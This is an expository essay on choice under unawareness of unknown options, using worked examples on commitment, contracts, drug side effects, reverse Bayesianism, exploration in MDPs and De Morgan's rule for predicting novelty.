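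Suppose Hal compares waiting with the plan that is worth 10 to him on average. He thinks there is a 20% chance that he will discover a phone worth 15 before he has to buy, and that otherwise he will follow the plan exactly. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11, so he should pay up to 1 to keep his choice open. The inequality for premise 4 gives the same figure, 0.2 × 5 × 1 = 1.

As with the tenant's lease, the answer depends on the estimates. If the chance is only 5%, for example, the limit falls to 0.25.

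Hal cannot get these figures by examining the phone, because he doesn't know what it is. Grant and Quiggin, in *Inductive Reasoning About Unawareness*, look for another source. They show that in the standard logic of belief and awareness, a player cannot believe that there are propositions he is unaware of, but they argue that he may still find the idea well supported by induction from his own past experience and from seeing how limited other people's awareness is. *Climate Change* applies their approach to the precautionary principle and makes the same point about hazards that a decision-maker has not considered.

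Hal might remember ten large purchases that he planned half a year ahead. In two of them he came across something better that he had not known about, and the improvement was worth about 5 each time. That would give him his 20% and his 15. But he chose which purchases to count. If he counted only phones, he might have three cases to go on, and if he counted everything he has ever bought, most of the cases would have little to do with phones. He also has to assume that the next six months will be like the earlier ones. Another buyer with the same history could reasonably arrive at half the price or double it. Piermont accordingly treats the strength of someone's aversion to commitment as purely subjective. (How an agent might estimate its chance of discovery is a subject for the case of the agent that must search for actions it does not know.)

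People may also ignore the unknown altogether. Proto and co-authors ran two pre-registered experiments in which something unforeseen happened to the participants. When the event was reasonably unforeseeable, participants did not seem to have expected anything unknown. A laboratory task may give people less reason to expect surprises than the phone market does, but the finding suggests that many buyers would pay nothing for the option to wait.

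### Why Avril keeps quiet about Haskell

So far Hal has dealt only with phones, which don't react to him. Piermont's second example involves other people, who do react, and shows how reluctance to commit can work against the person who feels it.

Avril wants to hire Hal for the summer to write a program. The best programming language for it depends on whether case 1 or case 2 arises, and neither of them knows which it will be. Hal has heard of C++ and Java. Avril also knows about Haskell, which would be better than Java for both of them in case 2. If Hal turns her down, he will develop an app of his own, and he knows he doesn't fully understand what he could achieve.

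At first he values a summer on his own at 3 in case 1 and 4 in case 2, and will accept any contract that gives him at least that much in each case. Hearing about Haskell would make him realise how little he knows about programming. He would then suspect that there is a lot more to discover and demand 6 in case 1 and 5 in case 2. Avril considers the two cases equally likely. Her main choices are these, if we match the languages in the story to Piermont's payoffs:

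| Avril's offer | Hal receives (case 1, case 2) | Hal demands | Avril's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ in case 1; Java in case 2 with an extra payment of 1 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3 |
| C++ in case 1; Haskell in case 2 | 3, 5 | 6, 5 | 4, but he refuses |
| C++ in case 1 with an extra payment of 3; Haskell in case 2 | 6, 5 | 6, 5 | 2.5 |

The second contract is better than the first for both of them. Avril would gain 1 on average, and Hal would gain 1 in case 2 and lose nothing in case 1. But she cannot propose it without mentioning Haskell, and once she has mentioned it he will hold out for more. She does better to offer Java and not mention Haskell. Hal's suspicion has some basis, since Piermont's payoffs include a fourth option that would be worth 6 to Hal in case 1, though nothing in the example leads him to find it.

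If Hal had not suspected that he was unaware of anything, a mother who wanted the best contract for herself would have told him about Haskell, because he would only have compared it with Java. Piermont proves that in this setting, if an accepted contract leaves out an option that both sides strictly prefer in exactly the same circumstances, the person who accepted it must be aware of his own unawareness. When interests conflict, one side can gain by concealing an option even if the other does not suspect that he is unaware of anything. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* describes a model by Francetich and Schipper in which one party designs contracts and the other knows more about possible costs.

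According to *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024), the better-informed party in that model readily points out high costs the designer has overlooked, but may not point out low ones.

Avril can get round the problem by offering a contract that prescribes C++ in case 1 and leaves case 2 open. Hal accepts, because he still demands only 3 in case 1. If case 2 arises, she tells him about Haskell, he asks for 5, and Haskell gives him 5. Her average is now 4. Piermont points out a weakness in this solution. Hal may wonder why the contract has a gap and raise his demands as a result. The model doesn't cover what happens then.

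### How a small commitment brings out new options

Hal might have heard about Haskell if he could have promised not to raise his demands. In *Iterated Revelation*, Piermont (2023) works out what kind of promise gets a better-informed person to talk. In one example, an investor must choose among three assets with a broker's help. The exchange rate will be favourable or unfavourable with equal probability, but the investor doesn't realise that it matters.

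| Asset | Investor, favourable rate | Investor, unfavourable rate | Broker, either rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Because the investor is unaware of exchange rates, he has to choose one asset for all circumstances. He picks B, which gives him 3 on average and the broker 2. If she explained exchange rates to him, he would choose A when the rate is favourable and B when it isn't. That would give him 5 and her 1, so she doesn't tell him about them.

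If the investor promises that B will stand unless the broker agrees to replace it, she can explain exchange rates without risk, since she can veto any contract that gives her less than 2. His best offer that she will accept is C at the favourable rate and B at the unfavourable one, which gives him 4 and her 3. (The contract printed in the paper is different, but with these payoffs it would leave the investor with only 2.) Giving up some of his freedom to respond to what he learns leaves him with more than keeping all of it would.

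The investor can make this promise without being able to describe what the broker might reveal or assign it a probability. Piermont shows that to do as well as possible in the worst case, he should make the offer in each round that would be best if she had nothing more to tell him. The drawback is that she can reveal things in whatever order suits her. If he cannot credibly commit to the promise, no arrangement can guarantee full disclosure. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) reaches a similar goal through payments that increase with the awareness a participant reports.

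This complicates premise 1 of the argument for flexibility, which assumes that the agent's choices don't affect what they later discover. An agent who learns of new possibilities from other people may discover fewer of them by refusing every commitment.

### Alice changes her mind in a game of Chicken

Commitments can also influence what an opponent does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. *The Commitment Races problem* observes that "the first one to throw out their steering wheel wins". A driver who wants to win this way has to commit early, when she has had little time to think of everything that matters.

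In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what such a driver should do if she later thinks of something that would have changed her plan. They worry that early advanced AI systems might rush into disastrous commitments. They start from *updateless* agents, who follow the policy that was best from their initial standpoint, even if a different action looks better later. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores awareness growth and sticks to her policy. An *open-minded* one asks which probabilities she should have had at the outset, given everything she can now think of, and switches to whichever policy still open to her is best by those probabilities. (Whether to stick to a plan one would no longer choose comes up again, as resolute choice, in the case of the machine with randomly drawn desires.)

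In the example, Alice plays against an opponent who can predict her policy perfectly. He moves first, and she sees his move before choosing hers. She gets 0 if he swerves and she keeps going, −1 if he keeps going and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Alice plans to keep going whatever he does. A normal opponent foresees this and swerves, so she expects to get 0.

Alice has overlooked the possibility of a crazy opponent, who keeps going whatever her policy is. The thought occurs to her only when she sees her opponent keep going. Let p be the probability that she now thinks she should have given to a crazy opponent at the outset. A policy of never swerving is worth −10p, since it costs her 10 against a crazy opponent and nothing against a normal one. A policy of swerving once she has thought of the crazy opponent is worth −1 against both, because a normal opponent will predict it too and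 keep going in order to put the thought into her head. She should therefore revise her policy if p is greater than 1/10. With p = 1/2, the figures are:

| Alice's policy | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded: never swerve | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded: swerve after the discovery | −1 | −1 | −1 |

None of Alice's policies is both ex-ante optimal and safe from exploitation. A policy is *ex-ante optimal* if it is the best one as judged from the outset, using the probabilities Alice now endorses. A policy is *exploitable* if an opponent can gain by making Alice aware of something and leave her worse off against him than her old policy would have. The open-minded policy is ex-ante optimal, but it is exploitable because the normal opponent can reduce her payoff from 0 to −1. The closed-minded policy cannot be exploited in this way,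 but it is worth −5 by her own estimate.

Macé and colleagues also define a compromise, in which the agent revises her policy unless doing so would make her exploitable. Under this compromise, Alice never swerves in this game, so her average is the same −5. They reject it because it gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation, and they prefer the ex-ante optimal version. This seems right given Alice's probabilities, since she loses 1 by being exploited and can lose 10 by refusing to learn. Someone who thought crazy opponents were rarer than one in ten would have no reason to revise the policy, and the two standards would lead to the same choice.

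The threshold is another instance of premise 4. Being able to revise leaves Alice 9 better off against a crazy opponent and 1 worse off against a normal one, so it benefits her when 9p > 1 − p, which again gives p > 1/10. Hal paid a fixed price to keep his choice open, whereas Alice's loss arises only because her opponent knows she is willing to change her mind. Against a less perceptive opponent, she might lose nothing.

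An open-minded agent may decide to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues list three possible reasons: constant revision may take too much computation, the agent may fear ending up with beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or others may respond better to a fixed policy because they can predict it more easily. But a fixed policy can stop making sense. If Alice discovers a rule that forbids the action she committed to, she can no longer use her old plan to decide what to do.

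## Two medicines with side effects no one can yet name

The phone buyer wants to wait because he suspects that there is something good he is unaware of, but people may also worry that the unknown thing is bad. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) models both attitudes, using the example of a patient choosing between two medicines for the same condition. Doctors have prescribed one for years, while the other is newly approved and did better in tests. Either could have long-term side effects that nobody has imagined.

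### Nine states

The patient can describe two outcomes, success and failure. Karni and Vierø add a catch-all outcome for anything that is neither. It may stand for one unknown outcome, for many or for none. A state specifies what each drug would do if she took it, so two drugs with three possible outcomes each give 3 × 3 = 9 states. Suppose she gives them these probabilities:

| | New drug succeeds | New drug fails | New drug does something unknown | Total |
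|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug succeeds | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Old drug fails | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Old drug does something unknown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |

She can fully describe only the four states at the top left, which have a total probability of 0.9. The zeros reflect her belief that the old drug has no undiscovered effects.

Karni and Vierø prove that if her choices satisfy certain axioms, most of them familiar from standard expected utility theory, she acts as if she gave each drug the value

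V = P(success) × u(success) + P(failure) × u(failure) + P(unknown) × u(unknown).

The new element is u(unknown), the *utility of the unknown*, which is low for someone who fears surprises and high for someone who finds them exciting. Only comparisons between utilities matter, so we can set success at 1 and failure at 0. Someone whose u(unknown) is −2 considers an unknown outcome worse than failure, by twice the difference between failure and success.

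In the theory, these numbers come from her choices among bets, so someone must be able to settle the bets afterwards. A bet can pay "whatever new outcome turns up" only in states where one does. Karni and Vierø therefore exclude bets that would pay the unknown outcome in the four describable states. To find P(unknown), a researcher could let her choose between a prize she wins if neither drug does anything unlisted and a stated chance of the same prize. If she is indifferent at a stated chance of 0.9, her P(unknown) is 0.1.

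### When the new drug is worth taking

The old drug is worth 0.6 to her, and the new one is worth 0.7 + 0.1 × u(unknown), so the new drug is better only if u(unknown) is above −1. If u(unknown) is −2, the new drug is worth 0.5, and she refuses it. A patient who had never thought of unknown side effects would consider only the four describable states. For her, the new drug's success rate would be 0.7/0.9, or about 78%, and she would take it.

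As in the geoengineering example, someone more hopeful about the unknown could choose the new drug even if it were less likely to succeed than the old one. The probability of a surprise matters too. If the patient gave the unknown a probability of only 0.01 and moved the rest to failure, she would refuse the new drug only if u(unknown) were below −10.

Her choices can also show that she suspects something is missing from her list. With u(unknown) at −2, she would rather bet on the new drug succeeding than on the old one, but she takes the old one. If success and failure were the only outcomes she had in mind, taking a drug would be like betting on it, so she would take the drug she preferred to bet on. Karni and Vierø propose this mismatch as a test of awareness of unawareness. The test isn't conclusive, since she may be worried about a particular side effect that the researcher left off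 the list.

### Being able to stop

Suppose she can stop taking the new drug as soon as something unexpected happens, which limits the loss to 0.5. The new drug is then worth 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65, compared with 0.6 for the old one, so being able to stop makes her willing to take the new drug. She would give up as much as 0.05, the difference between the two values, for check-ups that made stopping possible.

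She can make a contingent plan today to stop taking the medicine if anything happens that isn't on the leaflet. Unlike the phone buyer, she already knows what she would do, even though she can't name the side effect.

However, when she puts the loss at 0.5, she assumes that the side effect will appear in time and fade once she stops. She can't check this directly, because she can't describe the side effect. If stopping works for only a share r of unknown side effects, and she still loses 2 from each of the others, an unknown side effect is worth −2 + 1.5r on average. She should then take the new drug only if r is above two thirds. The assumption is weakest for long-term side effects, since many of them may appear too late for stopping to help.

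### Good surprises and bad ones

A single value for the unknown averages over surprises that may be very different. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, gives the example of sildenafil, which was being tested for high blood pressure in the vessels that supply the lungs. The trials revealed an unexpected side effect, and the drug became Viagra. With COVID-19 vaccines, by contrast, sceptics worried about harmful effects that no one had ever seen.

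If the patient distinguishes good unknown outcomes from bad ones, each drug has four possible outcomes, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 states. An outsider can check whether something unlisted has happened, but not whether it is the good or the bad surprise she had in mind, so nobody could settle a bet on "a bad surprise". Vierø gives conditions under which an observer can still describe her as maximising expected utility, with an attitude to the unknown that may differ between actions. For example, she might prefer one of two new drugs with identical probabilities only because she expects its surprises to be better. An observer who assumed a single value for the unknown could wrongly conclude that she is inconsistent.

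The distinction also affects the value of stopping. Suppose half of the new drug's unknown effects are worth 1 and the other half −5, so the average is again −2. Stopping leaves her at −0.5 in either case.

| What she can do | Average value of the unknown | Value of the new drug |
|---|---|---|
| She cannot stop | −2 | 0.50 |
| She stops if anything new happens | −0.5 | 0.65 |
| She sees what it is, and stops only if it is bad | 0.25 | 0.725 |

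The fixed plan to stop the medicine at any new side effect protects her from harmful ones, but it would also make her give up a welcome one. She does better if she can see the side effect before deciding whether to stop.

*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends Karni and Vierø's model to many periods. The agent cannot write a contingent plan that is sure to remain optimal, because a discovery may change what she wants to do next. In each period she plans using her best estimate of her future preferences, and she revises the plan when her awareness grows. She still thinks the earlier plan was right, given what she was aware of when she made it. Vierø applies the model to investors and finds that asset prices fluctuate more when awareness can grow.

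### Precaution when surprises are mostly bad

The split between good and bad surprises suggests a limited case for precaution. Let g be the share of good surprises. If treatment cannot be stopped, the unknown is worth g × 1 + (1 − g) × (−5) = 6g − 5. This is above −1 only if g is greater than two thirds, so someone whose past surprises were mostly bad should refuse the new drug. Grant and Quiggin's argument from past experience applies here too, since a record of surprises can also show whether they tend to be good or bad.

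Grant and Quiggin also proposed a stricter model in 2015, described by Karni and Vierø, in which a favourable surprise is better than any ordinary outcome and an unfavourable one is worse than any. The agent groups actions by whether they are open to favourable surprises, unfavourable surprises or neither, and ranks every action in the last group above every action open to unfavourable surprises. A patient who put the new drug in the unfavourable group would refuse it even if it had a 99% success rate.

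This rule may suit someone who has no idea how likely a surprise is, since it doesn't require a probability. But it treats a slight rash and a fatal reaction alike if both are unforeseen, and the result depends entirely on how she sorts the actions. Familiar actions can also have unforeseen effects. If the old drug had a 2% chance of doing something unknown instead of failing, the new drug would be better whenever u(unknown) was above −1.25, rather than above −1. If she put both drugs in the unfavourable group, the rule alone would no longer settle the choice.

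The case for precaution also weakens if she can stop taking the drug. If stopping limits every bad surprise to −0.5, the unknown is worth 1.5g − 0.5. This is above −1 even when g is zero, so she should take the new drug even if she expects every surprise to be bad. A poor record of surprises is therefore mainly a reason to avoid choices she can't undo.

### Disliking what one does not understand

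Someone may avoid the new drug even if she expects good and bad surprises to balance out. Walker and Dietz (2018), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, call this *ignorance aversion* and illustrate it with an oil trader who can bet on a horse. She believes the horse will win if it has recovered from an injury and lose if it hasn't, so she thinks she understands the bet. She can also bet that an investment in oil will pay more than $1.1 million. She can think of only two influences on the oil price, war and peace in the Middle East, and the price could vary widely under either.

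She may prefer betting on the horse to betting on the oil investment, and also prefer betting against the horse to betting against the oil investment. No probabilities can justify both preferences, because the first implies that the horse is more likely to win than the investment is to pay off, and the second implies the opposite. Her choices are therefore irrational by standard theory. Walker and Dietz think she may be justified, because in both cases she chooses the bet she understands.

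In their model, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σₛ π(s) × u(Eₛ[φ(payoff of a)]).

Here π(s) is the probability of state s, and Eₛ is the average over the payoffs she thinks a could still have if s occurs. The function φ describes her attitude to this remaining uncertainty, and v(x) = u(φ(x)) describes her attitude to ordinary lotteries. She is ignorance averse exactly when u is convex, meaning it gets steeper as its argument increases.

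Suppose v(x) = x, so that she doesn't mind ordinary risk, and φ(x) = √x, which makes u(y) = y². A coin toss for 0 or 100 euros is worth 50 euros to her. Now suppose she doesn't understand an action but thinks it is equally likely to pay 0 or 100 euros whichever state occurs. The average of √0 and √100 is 5, and 5² = 25, so the action is worth only 25 euros to her.

Walker and Dietz apply this to climate policy. A policy-maker might compare building wind farms with pouring iron into the ocean to feed plankton that absorb carbon dioxide. If she is averse to ignorance, she would favour the wind farms when both have the same expected benefit but she is less sure what the iron would do.

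Ignorance aversion is different from a preference for flexibility. An ignorance-averse patient might choose a well-understood but irreversible operation over a new pill she could stop taking at any time. The model also assumes she knows the full range of payoffs, even if she can't say what would produce them. It therefore suits investors better than patients who fear a kind of harm they have never heard of.

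### When the patient cannot decide

So far we have assumed that the patient can always put a number on the unknown. *Awareness of Unawareness Begets Indecisiveness*, listed in Tel Aviv University's *Economic Theory Workshop 2025-2026* as a June 2026 talk by Karni, drops this assumption. The decision-maker knows that her actions may have consequences she can't predict, but she can't assess how those consequences would affect her welfare, so she can't compare some of her options.

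For example, if u(unknown) can be anything from −3 to 1, the new drug is worth between 0.4 and 0.8, and the old one is worth 0.6. If she prefers one drug only when it is better at every possible value of u(unknown), she prefers neither. She then has no more reason to take the old drug than the new one, so this isn't a reason for caution. If she stays with the old drug, it is through habit or some other rule.

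Being able to stop taking the new drug can end the indecision. If stopping limits the loss to 0.5, u(unknown) lies between −0.5 and 1, and the new drug is worth between 0.65 and 0.8, which makes it the better choice at every value in the range. A reversible choice can therefore help someone who has no settled estimate of the unknown, as long as she is confident about how much she could lose.

### What a discovery does to her beliefs

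Suppose doctors discover that the new drug can destroy a patient's sense of taste, a side effect no one had thought of. She can now describe three outcomes, and a new catch-all covers whatever is still unknown. The nine states become sixteen. She can fully describe nine of them, up from four, but she can't fully describe the other seven, up from five.

Ordinary Bayesian learning rules out states and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø's *reverse Bayesianism* is a rule for adding states. The states that a person could already describe keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Each state that she could describe only partly splits into a group of more detailed ones, and the total probabilities of these groups also stay in the same ratios.

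The rule doesn't determine how much probability a person still assigns to the unknown. Karni and Vierø allow a person's sense of ignorance to shrink, stay constant or grow. When explorers mapped new regions of the Earth, fewer remained to be found. The discovery of atoms and the structure of DNA answered some questions but made people realise how much more there was to learn.

In the table below, the patient gives the loss of taste a probability of 0.08 and a utility of −0.5. The utility of the remaining unknown stays at −2, and she can't limit the loss by stopping.

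| New drug | Before the discovery | Sense of ignorance shrinks | Stays constant | Grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Failure | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Loss of taste | not yet described | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Still unknown | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Value of the drug | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

Success remains three and a half times as likely as failure in every column. Learning of a harmful side effect makes her switch to the new drug if the discovery reassures her that little else is hidden, because the harm is milder than she had feared. If the discovery makes her suspect more surprises, she has a stronger reason to refuse the drug.

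Keeping the ratios fixed makes sense if the discovery is irrelevant to the older possibilities, but it may be relevant. The loss of taste might show that the drug acts on the nerves and not on the liver, which could change how likely it is to succeed. The rule also prevents her from learning a general lesson about medicines. She gave zero probability to surprises from the old drug, so under the rule that probability stays at zero, however alarming the discovery about the new drug is.

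Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) tested the rule experimentally in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*. Participants did not systematically depart from it when the changed situation still contained elements of the old one. When the change might have replaced the old situation altogether, they eventually abandoned their earlier view of the odds. The rule therefore seems to describe how people add new possibilities to a view they still trust, but not how they respond when they lose that trust.

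All these discoveries concern outcomes. If someone developed a third drug, each of the nine original states would split into three, one for each thing the new drug might do, giving 27. Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new actions to future work, and Vierø's many-period model also keeps the set of actions fixed. Their results therefore bear only indirectly on the first two premises of the argument for flexibility, which are about discovering better options. (The agent that must search for actions it does not know faces that problem directly.)

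### Whether surprises make people cautious

Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how people feel about risks they already understood. Experiments on this assumption disagree.

Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion*, had 508 participants choose repeatedly between a lottery and a sure payment. For the first 16 choices, most participants faced a lottery with seven outcomes, which ranged from losing 20 euros to winning 14 and included a chocolate bar. One group saw all the outcomes and their probabilities, and another saw only the outcomes. A third group saw four of the outcomes and no probabilities, and knew that there might be other outcomes. Everyone then made the same 16 choices, this time with fully described lotteries that had two outcomes.

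In these later choices, the three groups took the lottery 9.63, 9.17 and 8.91 times on average. The difference was larger for lotteries with widely spread payoffs. The regressions suggest that the third group gave the spread roughly 80% more weight than the fully informed group did (the paper puts it at 90%). To test whether the threat of a loss explained this, Mengel and colleagues ran another 85 people with a hidden gain of 20 euros in place of the 20-euro loss. These people were also more averse to spread than the fully informed group, so a bad surprise doesn't seem necessary for the effect.

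Ma and Schipper (2017), in *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, expected a similar result but didn't find one. Their 437 participants valued the same five-outcome lottery before and after facing a second lottery. Some groups saw only three of the second lottery's five outcomes, and only some of these groups were warned that others were hidden. Exposure to hidden outcomes made no significant difference to how people valued the first lottery. Ma and Schipper call their test weak because it measured attitudes to only one lottery and the hidden outcomes were never losses.

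They also suggest an explanation for the earlier result. Participants in the study by Mengel and colleagues went from a lottery with seven outcomes to lotteries with two, and those who had met hidden outcomes may have suspected that the later lotteries had them too. They were told that there were none, but may not have believed it. If so, they were still allowing for unknown risks rather than being more averse to known ones.

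A third experiment fits this explanation. Araujo and Piermont (2023), in *Unawareness and risk taking*, exposed people to unawareness through a task whose solutions were hard to find but easy to check. More exposure did not by itself change how much risk people took, but the groups with more exposure were more cautious about a lottery described in terms of the task than about one described neutrally. Surprises may make people wary of the setting where they occurred without changing their attitude to risk in general. In Karni and Vierø's model, this wariness would appear as a higher probability of the unknown or a lower utility for it, and the model's assumption about known risks could still hold.

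## An agent that must search for actions it does not know

People often discover new actions only by searching for them, whereas a patient who takes a new drug will find out about its side effects whether or not she looks for them. Someone playing a video game without the instructions presses keys until something happens, and a mathematician tries one line of attack after another. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) work out when such a search can succeed, and so when an agent has grounds to expect to discover new options (premise 1).

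The model extends a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of repeated choice. At each step the agent is in one of several states and picks an action, which earns her a reward and moves her to another state with probabilities that depend only on her present state and the action. She wants a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest average reward in the long run. In the usual version she has a full list of actions and only has to learn what they do, but here some actions are missing from her list, and she knows it. She can always choose an action called *explore*, which leaves her in the same state and may reveal a new action.

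### The discovery probability

The *discovery probability* D(j, t) is the chance that the agent's t-th attempt at exploring a state reveals a new action, if j actions remain undiscovered there and all her earlier attempts have failed. How it changes with t depends on the search. Someone looking for the power button on a new phone has fewer places left to check after each failure, so her chance rises. Someone testing possible actions at random has the same chance on every attempt. Someone looking for a proof has probably tried her best ideas first, so her chance falls.

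Halpern and his co-authors show that everything depends on the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …, which describes the hardest case, where only one action is left to find. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the chance that every attempt fails is at most e^(−sum). The results are:

- If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no method can guarantee that the agent learns to act nearly optimally.
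- If the sum is infinite, she can learn to act nearly optimally.
- She can do so in reasonable time exactly when the sum over the first T attempts is at least m₁ ln T + m₂ for every T, where m₁ and m₂ are constants and m₁ is positive.

Acting *nearly optimally* means getting an average reward within ε of the best policy's, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any chosen ε and δ. "Reasonable time" means time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ, and the time the best policy takes to get close to its long-run average reward.

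In their example of a hopeless search, the chance of success on attempt t is 1/(t+1)², so it is 1/4 at first, then 1/9, then 1/16. The chance of still having found nothing after T attempts is

(3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … = (T + 2) / (2(T + 1)),

which is always above one half. The agent may know that exactly one action is missing and even what it pays. She will still probably never find it, however long she looks.

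The table compares this search with three others, again with one action missing.

| Chance of success on attempt t | Sum over T attempts | Attempts for a 90% chance of success | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | T/20 | 45 | 90 |
| 1/(t+1) | grows like ln T | 9 | 99 |
| 1 − ln(t+1)/ln(t+2) | grows like ln(ln T) | 1,022 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1/(t+1)² | stays below 0.65 | impossible | impossible |

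The search with the lowest chance of success on its first attempt, 5%, reaches a 99% chance in the fewest attempts. Another search has a 37% chance on its first attempt but needs 10³⁰ attempts to reach 99%. So an agent can't tell from a promising start whether further searching will be productive.

An agent who follows the URMAX algorithm treats every action she hasn't tested as if it gave the maximum reward, so she tests it. She stops exploring a state once the probabilities of discovering a new action, summed over her attempts, reach ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states. With one state, δ = 0.2 and a constant 1/20 chance of discovery per attempt, she stops after 60 attempts, when the chance that she has missed an action is below 5%.

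This stopping rule ignores the reward the agent loses while searching. She cares only about her average reward over an unlimited future, and losses during a finite search don't change that average. Halpern and colleagues leave searches on a limited budget to later work.

She also has to know the discovery probability, which is feasible when she can describe the whole space she is searching. In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2020), a humanoid robot learns to walk by searching through sequences of joint positions. Only ten positions and up to five steps would already give 111,110 sequences, most of them useless, but a programmer can count them and work out the chance of finding a good one. Someone hoping for an unknown kind of opportunity has no such list of possibilities, so she can base an estimate only on the surprises she has already had.

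### Estimating the chance of something new

The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a way of using that record in 1838. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, explains it with an urn that at first holds one black ball. Whenever you draw a coloured ball, you put it back with another of the same colour. Whenever you draw the black ball, you put it back with a ball of a colour not yet in the urn. Drawing black stands for meeting something new. After n draws the urn holds n + 1 balls, one of them black, so the chance of meeting something new on the next draw is 1/(n + 1).

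If the black ball counts as θ balls, the chance becomes

θ / (n + θ).

With θ = 2, the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is 2/20 = 10% after 18 observations and 2/100 = 2% after 98. On average, the first 18 observations include about 5.1 different kinds, and the next 80 add only 3.3.

De Morgan did not clearly explain why anyone should adopt this rule. Zabell's justification starts with the beliefs a naturalist can have in an unfamiliar country. If she has never heard of pandas, she can't give a probability to seeing one, but she can give a probability to the pattern "the first and third animals are of one kind and the second is of another", which she can describe without naming any animal. If the order of her sightings carries no information, she should find this pattern as likely as "the second and third are of one kind and the first is of another". In general, patterns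 with the same group sizes should be equally likely. Many rules satisfy this condition, but Zabell shows that De Morgan's follows from a standard way of representing ignorance about how common the various kinds are.

Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, gives the rule a foundation in choice. Suppose the naturalist maximises expected utility, considers every pattern possible and treats patterns with the same group sizes alike. Suppose also that her bets on a known kind depend only on how often she has seen it and on n, and that her bets on a novelty depend only on n. She must then be using the rule, and a single bet is enough to find her θ. If she doesn't mind risk and θ is 2, then after one sighting she will value a ticket that pays 3 euros for a new kind at exactly 2 euros. The phone buyer's price for waiting combined the likelihood of a discovery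 with its value, while this bet measures the likelihood alone. (The rule also satisfies reverse Bayesianism, because a novelty leaves the relative probabilities of the known kinds unchanged.)

The simple rule ignores how many new kinds have already appeared. Navarro and Kemp (2017), in *None of the above*, give the example of chocolates drawn from a box. Three of one kind and one of another suggest that the box holds little variety, while four different chocolates suggest more kinds to come. The simple rule gives the same chance of a new kind in both cases. In their experiments, people's expectations of novelty rose after each new kind and fell after each repeat.

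A second parameter, α, captures this. If k is the number of kinds seen so far, the chance of a novelty is

(θ + αk) / (n + θ).

With θ = 2 and α = 0.2, someone who has found 5 kinds in 18 observations assigns a probability of 15% to the next observation being a new kind, while someone who has found 15 kinds in 18 observations assigns 25%. Schipper provides a foundation for this version too, by letting bets on a novelty depend on k as well as n.

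These rules describe how often novelties occur, whereas the discovery probability is conditional on something being left to find, so an agent can't simply substitute one for the other. But if an agent's discovery probability did fall like θ/(n + θ), the agent could learn in reasonable time, because the sum of these probabilities would grow like θ ln T. De Morgan's version, with θ = 1, corresponds to the search in the table that needs 99 attempts for a 99% chance of discovery.

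### When to stop paying for flexibility

The estimate can supply the probability that premise 4 needs. Suppose a small firm pays an extra 100 euros a month to be able to leave its software supplier at any time. Each month its staff try another program, which is either much like one they have seen or of a new kind. A program of a new kind is worth 1,000 euros to the firm on average if the firm is free to switch, and nothing if it isn't. The average counts useless discoveries as zero because the firm can ignore them.

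The firm should keep paying as long as

1,000 × θ/(n + θ) > 100.

With θ = 2, this holds until the agent has tried 18 programs. At that point another month of flexibility would just break even, and after that the agent should sign the long contract. The first 18 months of flexibility cost 1,800 euros and bring in about 5,100. Another 80 months would cost 8,000 euros and bring in about 3,300.

More generally, let g be the average gain from a discovery, multiplied by the extra share of discoveries that flexibility lets the agent use, and let c be the cost of staying flexible for one more period. The agent should stop paying once

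n ≥ θ × (g/c − 1).

Under the simple rule, the chance of a novelty falls every month whatever the firm finds, so it is enough to compare one month's cost with one month's gain. But under the two-parameter rule, a discovery raises the chance of another whenever α is above the current chance. In that case, if signing the contract ends the search, the firm may do well to pay for a month that loses a little on average, because it might learn that there is more to find.

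The firm needs an accurate θ to know when to stop, since it should stop after 9 months if θ = 1 and after 45 months if θ = 5. Assuming a fixed g is also optimistic, because each new program has to beat the best one found so far. If later discoveries bring smaller gains, the firm should stop sooner.

A more serious problem is that the rule applies only to observations made in similar circumstances. Schipper points out that a funding agency can reasonably treat many laboratories alike, although every inventor considers her own case unique. Some discoveries are so radical that they change those circumstances. Suppose that after 98 months a new technology transforms the software market. The firm's estimate is 2%, but if only the 8 months after the change are relevant, the estimate should be 2/10, or 20%. The rule does not specify which months to count.

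Discoveries can also open new fields. The first web browser, for example, made many other new kinds of program possible. The two-parameter rule accounts for this only partly. It treats the browser as one novelty, the same as a new kind of calculator, and its estimate of the chance of novelty still gradually falls unless novelties keep coming at a high rate. Zabell mentions a variant by Theo Kuipers in which this chance does not fall to zero. The variant suits a growing field better, but it breaks the symmetry between patterns, so Schipper's foundation doesn't cover it.

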